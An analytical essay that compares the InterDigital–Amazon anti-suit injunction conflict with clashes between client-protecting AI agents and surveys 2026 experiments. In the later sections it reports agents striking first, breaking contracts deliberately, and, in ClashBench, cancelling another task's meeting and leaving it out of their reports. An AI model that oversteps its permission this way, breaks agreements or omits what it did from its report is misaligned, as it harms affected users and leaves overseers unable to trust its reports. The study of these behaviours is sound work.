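On 2 December, Meade kept the order in force. He said that if Amazon won a licence in London, Amazon could rely on it in other courts, but InterDigital could continue its lawsuits there and argue that the licence had no effect. Those courts would decide for themselves.

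The Mannheim judges had waited for this judgment, but it did not reassure them. On 22 December, they confirmed their order and held that the order also covered the final terms if those terms would prevent InterDigital from enforcing its patents in their court. They raised the possible penalties to €50 million per breach and €500,000 a day, according to Osborne Clarke's *The InterDigital and Amazon SEP saga heats up* (2026), and sent their decision to the European Commission. A week later, their appeal court refused to suspend the order.

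#### The halted settlement

At a hearing Meade called on 4 February 2026, the companies turned out to agree on almost everything about the injunctions. InterDigital did not object to a trial of the final terms and did not think Amazon had broken the Mannheim order. It had already proposed that both sides withdraw their injunctions. The lawyers for both sides spent the lunch break consulting their clients about a deal.

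The Mannheim judges heard about this from the media. In an order two days later, the Unified Patent Court (2026) demanded an explanation and a transcript. On 11 February, it welcomed the negotiations but told Amazon what any deal had to take into account. The judges objected to a claim that would let Amazon seek damages if InterDigital refused the licence set in London. They reasoned that the risk of owing damages merely for continuing its lawsuits in Mannheim would deter InterDigital as much as a penalty for disobeying an injunction.

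The negotiations stopped. Amazon offered to withdraw the damages claim for the countries the Unified Patent Court covers. On 27 February the Mannheim judges still found Amazon in breach, although InterDigital had not asked for that finding. To avoid a penalty, Amazon had to promise both courts that it would not seek damages over the Mannheim lawsuits.

#### One court stops

On 5 March, Meade (2026) let Amazon make the promise in his court. He considered ordering InterDigital to narrow the Mannheim injunction, but thought this would cause more conflict and might not work. If neither the judges nor the parties could calm matters, he wrote, one court had to decide "to take no further action", and he concluded that his court should do so. The hearing was the seventh he had spent wholly or mainly on the injunctions.

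His restraint did not end the friction immediately. Four days later, the Unified Patent Court questioned whether Amazon's promise was binding in England and called Meade's criticism of its report to the Commission a further escalation. Later that month, the court criticised Amazon again but imposed no sanction, as ip fray's *UPC Mannheim LD agrees with UK judge on Amazon's declaration being nonsense* (2026) reported.

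The judges heard the appeal in Luxembourg on 28 May. Their preliminary view was that, for procedural reasons, the Mannheim order covered only temporary licences, according to ip fray's *UPC Court of Appeal says interference through UK interim licenses will not be tolerated* (2026). Meade and both companies had read the order the same way in October. But the judges also suggested that English declarations about temporary licences could be unacceptable if they discouraged a patent owner from suing in the Unified Patent Court.

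They never ruled on either point. Three days after the hearing, the companies completed an agreement to let arbitrators set the final terms, according to ip fray's *InterDigital-Amazon binding arbitration agreement was reached shortly after UPC CoA hearing* (2026). The agreement covered all their lawsuits, including the London trial due to begin on 15 September. On 15 July, the Unified Patent Court closed the appeal after InterDigital withdrew its application with Amazon's consent.

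### Two defensive orders

The Mannheim judges described their injunction as "a purely defensive mechanism", and Meade said his injunction protected his court's power to hold a trial. As in the security dilemma, each court threatened the other's proceedings by protecting its own.

Meade's order stopped InterDigital from interfering with the London trial but did not block any of its patent claims, whereas the Mannheim order stopped Amazon from claiming a temporary licence at all, without sending the claim to a better-placed court. The House of Lords had lifted the *Laker* injunction because of a similar problem. But which order looks defensive depends on which move one counts as the first, and the Mannheim judges saw the temporary licence itself as the attack because its purpose was to give Amazon a defence against lawsuits elsewhere.

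### Why the judges misunderstood each other

Meade traced essentially all the later problems to the fact that the Mannheim order blocked only part of his case. Nobody in London was sure which part. He recorded his understanding on 9 October, and the Mannheim judges corrected it 74 days later, on 22 December. Only they could say what their order meant, but he had no way to ask them, so he asked InterDigital.

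In an earlier patent dispute, he had tried to write to European judges directly to avoid clashes between their timetables. They seem to have taken it badly, perhaps because they thought he wanted his own case to go first.

Judges therefore learned about each other's cases mainly from long written judgments and from the parties, who had reasons to make the other court look bad. InterDigital's lawyers told the Mannheim court that they might be punished under the English order for arguing their client's case, and the judges asked whether they themselves could be in breach. Neither fear had any basis in English law, and a short message between the courts could have dispelled both.

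In December, the Mannheim judges complained that Meade had not explained what a London licence would mean for their cases. He had explained it in a judgment of nearly 40 pages, and he suspected that they had overlooked the passages. The judges also relied on a transcript in which he discussed only a hypothetical contract, although he had warned them that transcripts do not show what a judge has decided.

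This account comes from one of the judges involved in the conflict. Better communication might not have prevented the conflict. In February, the Mannheim judges wrote that the transcript of the latest London hearing had made the English position on damages sufficiently clear to them for the first time. They then objected to that position more firmly, which complicated the settlement. They may have misread parts of the transcript, but they did disagree with the English position on damages.

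### Whether reciprocity makes courts cooperate

Courts could also discourage such conflicts by treating foreign courts as those courts treat them. Most of the evidence that this works comes from how pairs of countries have handled each other's judgments.

Chinese and Japanese courts have refused to enforce each other's judgments, and each refusal gave the other country a reason to continue. In the 1990s, a court in Dalian, China, refused a Japanese judgment because the two countries had no treaty and no record of reciprocity. A court in Osaka refused a Chinese judgment in 2003, citing China's position, and courts in Tokyo refused another in 2015.

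China's relations with Germany developed differently. A Berlin court recognized a Chinese judgment in 2006, reasoning that reciprocity could never begin if each country waited for the other to go first. In 2013, a court in Wuhan relied on that decision when it recognized a German judgment. Singapore enforced a Chinese judgment in 2014, and a court in Nanjing enforced a Singaporean one in 2016.

These cases suggest that courts respond to one another, but there are few of them, and China also had economic reasons to become more open. In 2022, its Supreme People's Court relaxed the requirement, so that a foreign judgment may qualify if the other country's law would allow recognition of a Chinese one, even if no court there has recognized one yet.

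There is less evidence that refusing recognition makes another country change its rules. In a 2017 comparison of many countries, the legal scholar Béligh Elbalti described the reciprocity requirement as "a lot of bark but not much bite". After the US Supreme Court refused to treat a French judgment as conclusive in *Hilton v. Guyot*, French courts kept re-examining the merits of foreign judgments until 1964. New York had dropped its reciprocity condition in 1926, so American pressure is unlikely to explain why they stopped.

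Clients' AIs could follow the Berlin court's example and cooperate first. If the hospital's AI and the firm's AI each wait for the other to honour a notice first, they may never begin. An AI that goes first, and retaliates only after a clear breach, risks little if the first measure it accepts is small and reversible.

### What faster machines could fix

Protective AIs could remove most of the delay. If the hospital's AI forbids changes to the gateway, the firm's AI can ask at once whether this includes installing a filter. If the two shared a log of notices, neither would depend on press reports to learn what the other had done.

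Some ambiguity would remain. The Mannheim order covered any "equivalent" measure because Amazon might otherwise have sought the same result under another name. The clients' ban on disabling measures also depends on a measure's effect, and two AIs can disagree about that effect however quickly they read the definition.

A direct channel would also be less useful to the AIs at the gateway than to judges. Meade and the Mannheim judges had no stake in what Amazon paid for video patents, so they could have given each other fairly neutral answers. Each AI would serve one side, as the companies' lawyers did, so neither could simply take the other's word about an infection or an alarm.

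Speed is also a problem. The courts' conflict lasted long enough for the companies to propose peace and for Meade to consider whether to stop, but two AIs could exchange as many measures before either client noticed. Clients could limit this by requiring both AIs to stop after, say, the second countermeasure and leave the gateway in a state fixed by contract.

### Who is entitled to decide

Faster communication would not settle the main disagreement, because the English and Mannheim courts each reason from principles the other does not fully share. The English courts treat a promise to license patents as one worldwide contract that a single court can interpret. The Mannheim judges accept that an English court can set a price, but not that InterDigital should suffer any consequence for ignoring that price and enforcing its patents in Mannheim.

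Courts can also reach contradictory results without blocking each other. In spring 2026, courts in London, Munich and Chongqing ruled within two days of one another on a licence between Samsung and the Chinese company ZTE. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) reports that the London court set Samsung's payment at $392 million, while the Munich court said it would have set $640 million. The London judge started from ZTE's 2020 licence with Apple. The Munich judges assumed that all the mobile patents in a phone were together worth 8% of an average phone price of $170, and that ZTE owned 5.7% of them, which gives about $0.77 per phone before discounts and other adjustments.

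Sharing documents might have narrowed the gap, since the Munich court did not have the Apple licence in evidence. But the Munich judges said the licence would not have been a suitable comparison anyway, because American sanctions had put ZTE under pressure. The London judge knew about the sanctions and adjusted the price for them. Two AIs with identical information could likewise disagree about how to weigh a missed alarm against a possible infection.

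The parties can often end such a conflict by choosing who decides. *Amazon and InterDigital will settle their FRAND dispute through arbitration* (Klos, 2026) compares that agreement with two other disputes, in which the companies dropped their infringement claims and let the High Court in London set the price. A temporary licence had started the conflict over Amazon. The court also granted one in the dispute between Huawei and TP-Link, one of the two, but it caused no such conflict because both sides had agreed to the London proceedings.

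The hospital and the firm could likewise name an arbiter in their contract. Their AIs would then need instructions to drop a measure as soon as both clients agree. InterDigital was ready to release Amazon from the injunction InterDigital had requested, but the Mannheim judges insisted that a settlement needed their approval. An AI that defended control of the gateway as an end in itself could obstruct its client in the same way.

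Clients that have never dealt with each other have no such contract. A conflict between them may end only when one side stops, as the House of Lords did in 1984 and Meade did in 2026. Both stopped without an order from a higher authority, partly out of concern for how courts should treat each other. A purely client-bounded AI would stop only if continuing seemed worse for its own client.

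## Do AI agents hold back when striking first or breaking a deal would pay?

An AI that works for one side has more reason to continue a conflict than Meade did. Researchers have tested how AI agents behave in similar positions, mostly in games and simulations published in 2026. An older record comes from software that edited real Wikipedia pages.

### Wikipedia's bots

Volunteers on Wikipedia run small programs called bots that repair links, tidy formatting and remove vandalism. In 2017, Milena Tsvetkova and three colleagues reported how often these bots undid one another's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people about three times. Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years, and newspapers described the conflict as a war.

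Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the question later that year and found that most of the reversals were routine maintenance. Suppose an old page title forwards readers to an article. When an editor renames the article, a bot updates the forwarding address. If another editor then restores the old name, a second bot changes the address back. Both bots did what their owners wanted, but someone counting reversals would record a conflict. Real disputes between bots occurred but were rare.

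The bots had no clients to defend, and Wikipedia's community could block any bot that misbehaved, so they are weak evidence about how protective AIs would behave. The reanalysis is more useful as a warning that cooperation can look like conflict in a log. For example, a gateway log might show two AIs opening and closing a connection all night because they are following an agreed schedule.

### Attacking first

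In the simplest test of restraint, two agents choose at the same time in each round between attacking and doing nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks. Each agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, attacks by both sides third, and being attacked while doing nothing worst. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) ran this game with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet, 20 times each in four conditions. The program stopped any game that reached ten rounds, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

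| Condition | Games that ended in attack | Attacks that came in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents who know the last round | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents who can exchange messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Sonnet never attacked in the standard game, while the other three models attacked in 52 of their 60 games.

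Much of the rise in conflict with a third agent may occur simply because there is one more agent that could start it. If each agent independently holds back 59% of the time, all of them hold back in 35% of games with two agents and 21% of games with three, so conflict occurs in 65% and 79% of games. However, Sonnet did change its behaviour, attacking in 30% of games with three agents.

When the agents knew which round was the last, every game ended in attack. In the last round there is no future peace to protect, so both sides attack. Knowing this, neither side has a reason to hold back in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gemini and GPT-5 wrote out this argument before attacking. If a contract between the hospital and the firm had a fixed end date, it could create the same incentive, so automatic renewal would be safer.

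The messages were not binding, and agents could read each other's messages only from the second round on. Since nearly all the attacks came in the first round, the drop from 65% to 42.5% must have come mostly from agents expecting to talk rather than from what they said. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that neither side attack without announcing it a round ahead, which is close to a notice rule.

Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but attacking is more attractive in this game than in the cases Jervis described. An agent gains by attacking even a partner it knows to be peaceful, and it never faces retaliation because the attack ends the game. By contrast, silencing the alarms does not in itself benefit the hospital. The 65% is therefore a poor estimate of how often protective AIs would strike first, though the comparison between conditions is still informative.

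### Backing down in a crisis

Agents have more ways to retreat in a longer game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

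No model chose any of the eight options that meant giving something up, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they made the other side comply.

Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. This weakens the case for building trust through small, reversible measures, because an AI that honours notices about a filter may still ignore one about the whole gateway.

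Deadlines changed the results here too. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one, mostly by escalating sharply after a long period of restraint. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

Payne also built in accidents. The software occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a harsher one, and only that side knew this had happened. Its opponent was in a similar position to the firm's AI, which sees a new administrator account but not the reason for it. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars followed such accidents, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme step both times.

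The models played leaders with assigned temperaments in games that always produced a winner, so a concession meant losing. A hospital's AI that reopens a gateway loses nothing comparable. There were also few games, given that the models' answers vary. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) sought advice from eight models in 151 scenarios, asking each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions.

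### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four arrangements that might restrain AI agents, using games where each player gains by being selfish but both do better if neither is. They matched six models in every combination and told each to maximise its own points.

In one of the games, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (take the selfish option). If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The table gives the average over all four games, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

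| Arrangement | Share of the possible joint gain | Closest legal tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | None |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | Reciprocity between two states |
| Reputation with changing partners | 23–32% | Comity that depends on a state's general record |
| Mediator | 70% | An arbiter both sides accept |
| Contract | 80% | A contract under which the party at fault pays |

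In repeated play, a player can punish a partner for defecting earlier. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Over five rounds, two players who always cooperate get 10 each. A player who defects in the first round gets 3 for that round, plus 4 over the remaining four rounds if the partner defects in all of them, for a total of 7.

Under the reputation systems, players met a new partner each round and saw how that partner had treated others. This worked much less well. Adding the history of the partner's earlier partners reduced the gain from 32% to 23%. The models punished known defectors, but they also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. If clients' AIs behave the same way, the hospital's good conduct towards one supplier may do little to make the next one cooperate.

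A mediator in these games is a program that follows a public plan and plays for anyone who delegates the choice to it. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Under that plan, delegating carries no risk in the prisoner's dilemma, because the mediator never cooperates with a player who didn't delegate. The average was lower for mediators than for contracts, mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B, often failed to delegate.

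Contracts change the payoffs. If each player agrees to pay the other 2 for defecting, a player who defects against a cooperator ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The agents had to write and vote on such contracts themselves, and one good proposal was often enough for everybody.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population of users who gradually switch to whichever model scores best. The joint gain rose to 99% or more with repeated play, mediators or contracts, but fell to 2% without any of them. Competition between AI developers might therefore help clients who already have a working agreement and hurt those who don't.

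These results favour an agreed arbiter and enforceable payments over reputation. However, the software carried out every mediator's decision and every payment, so no agent could accept a contract and then break it. In all the games, both sides could also gain from cooperation, whereas a priority rule requires one side to accept a loss.

### Whether agents keep their contracts

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) removed the automatic enforcement. In their main simulation, a customer and a caterer agree on a contract in ordinary language and carry it out over eleven weeks of payments and deliveries, while prices change and ingredients spoil. To study breaches separately from negotiation, they gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept its side of the deal until the agent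 broke the contract.

The agents broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90% of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. It ended up 6.5% better off than a program that kept the contract. Making contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the breaches, so bad luck was not the main cause.

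An AI model that read the agents' reasoning classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but 55.6% of the suppliers'. Suppliers had the harder task of planning purchases under uncertainty, and some of their breaches look like poor planning.

The agents had been instructed only to maximise their payoff. When Sajja and Zimmermann told them not to break a contract first, or gave them reasons to expect future dealings with the same partner, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. A client who wants an honest agent can therefore prevent most breaches by adding a sentence to its instructions. But the client who writes the instructions is also the one who would profit from a breach, and suppliers that followed the new instructions earned clearly less than the compliant program.

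In the negotiations, the agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 cases, but without prompting they never added fallback terms, such as what to do after a missed delivery. Clients who want an emergency rule for the gateway would probably have to ask for one.

How a contract is enforced also matters. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* uses a board game in which two copies of the same model cross a grid of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither can finish alone. The agents can promise to pay for each other's steps. Without a contract, they failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, though sometimes they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

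On the boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time when a program carried out the agreed payments. They finished only 46% of the time when the contract was in ordinary language and another AI interpreted it at each step. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but neither usually covered the whole route. Players with the ordinary-language version accepted half as many further trades, often explaining that the contract was enough. This favours precise rules that software can apply for the gateway, but the experiment used older or smaller models and mostly ran each board once per model.

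### Taking what another task is using

*ClashBench* comes closest to testing whether AI agents follow the hawk-dove game's convention that whoever holds something first keeps it. Xie and colleagues ran 17 models on its 268 cases, in which the earlier task was an ordinary program. In one case, the agent had to book a room for eight people. Qwen3.8-Max found a regular team meeting in the only suitable room, cancelled it, made the booking and reported success without mentioning the meeting.

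Agents recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered with the other task. They completed their own task at the other's expense in 54.5% of runs even when a lock or reservation marked the resource as taken. That rate fell to 13.9% when the two tasks only slowed each other down.

Adding a sentence that asked agents to avoid affecting existing work reduced the overall rate only from 44.5% to 38.2%. The improvement was much larger in the catering experiment, where the instruction named the exact act to avoid. A general duty to be considerate may therefore restrain an AI less than a specific rule about who goes first.

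The results are also discouraging for the view that an AI should stop and ask. When the agent reported the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% of runs and left the decision to the user in 19.4%. In about a third of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues checked, the final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it, so an engineer relying on the report would not know there had been a clash.

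But the agents broke no rule, because their instructions did not say who owned the earlier task or that it had priority. No second AI defended it either. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records who holds a resource and blocks others from displacing them. In 60 test cases with two very small models, the software prevented every unauthorised takeover. When the models were only instructed to spare the existing task, the takeover rate was 73.3%. The protection failed when a program that was still running did not renew its claim. Clients whose notices expire would need to guard against the same mistake.

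### When one agent is stronger

Critics of bargaining worry that the client with the better AI will get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested this in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect bargained with a seller who did not. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group in none.

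Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually got a larger share of the joint gain. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer received 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5 Mini received 35.2%. Strength was a much weaker predictor of the share between models from different companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to strong models from the other two companies.

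The instructions about patience accounted for 90% of the differences in the split in the experiment. An agent that believes it loses little by waiting can hold out for more, so a client may gain by telling its agent to be patient even when the client is in a hurry. If both clients do this, agreement will probably take longer. The agents already needed about three rounds where theory predicts 1.25, and under Liang and Xu's assumptions 21% to 34% of the possible gain was lost to the delay. At a closed gateway, the patients would bear most of that loss.

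The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more helps an agent negotiate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that less-informed agents tended to get worse terms, and that in one setting a moderate information gap nearly eliminated agreements. The study used only three runs per group. By contrast, in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the agent that knew more about its partner made concessions and got less in return for them. It had a good idea of what its partner wanted but did not use this to advance its own aims.

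Stronger agents could also crowd out weaker ones without negotiating. Lee and colleagues worry that the agents of well-resourced users could take most of the available appointment slots.

### An experiment on priority rules

No published experiment appears to test a priority rule between two AIs that each protect a client. In the games above, agents worked for points or payoffs, and nobody else suffered if they failed. An AI charged with protecting patients might be more or less willing to break a rule than one that collects points. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected even the simpler problem of keeping an agent loyal to its principal when the person it is talking to pressures it.

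Researchers could test this directly in a simulation of the gateway. Two models from different companies would each receive a client, a description of that client's losses and the tools to isolate machines, change passwords and reroute alarms. The gateway would be infected in some runs and clean in others. Sometimes an accident would lock one side out, and its AI would have to judge whether malware, the other AI or a fault was the cause. The researchers would vary four things.

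| What varies | Versions | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| How the AIs settle a clash | No rule, first notice, fixed ranking, emergency measure that lapses, bargaining, or stop and ask | Which approach leaves the clients and patients with the smallest losses |
| Enforcement | Instruction only, contractual penalty, or software that blocks a breach | Whether the AIs follow a rule they are able to break |
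| Extra loss from giving way | From 10 to 200, with a penalty of 50 for a breach | Whether an AI obeys only while obeying is cheaper |
| Who has to give way | Each side in turn, or always the same side | Whether a one-sided rule breaks down sooner |

The third comparison tests whether an AI follows the rule only to avoid the penalty or because of the agreement itself. With a penalty of 50, an AI that only compares its client's losses would follow the rule when giving way would lose the client 40, and break it when giving way would lose the client 60. An AI that follows the rule at both levels is treating the agreement as a reason in itself. Researchers could also vary the instructions, from protecting the client by any means to protecting it within the agreement.

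Control runs with only one AI would confirm that each case is a real clash. Software should count breaches, countermeasures and losses from the system's logs, because the agents' own reports may leave them out. The logs should also follow a principle in *MPAC* and let each client check independently who did what and on what information. Detecting a fall in the breach rate from 45% to 30% by the usual statistical standards would take about 160 independent runs of each version for each pair of models.

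A later stage could involve two real organisations and a test gateway that carries no live alarms. The organisations' own engineers would write the instructions and answer questions at their normal speed. This would show whether clients tell their AIs to respect the agreement after learning what they lose by it.
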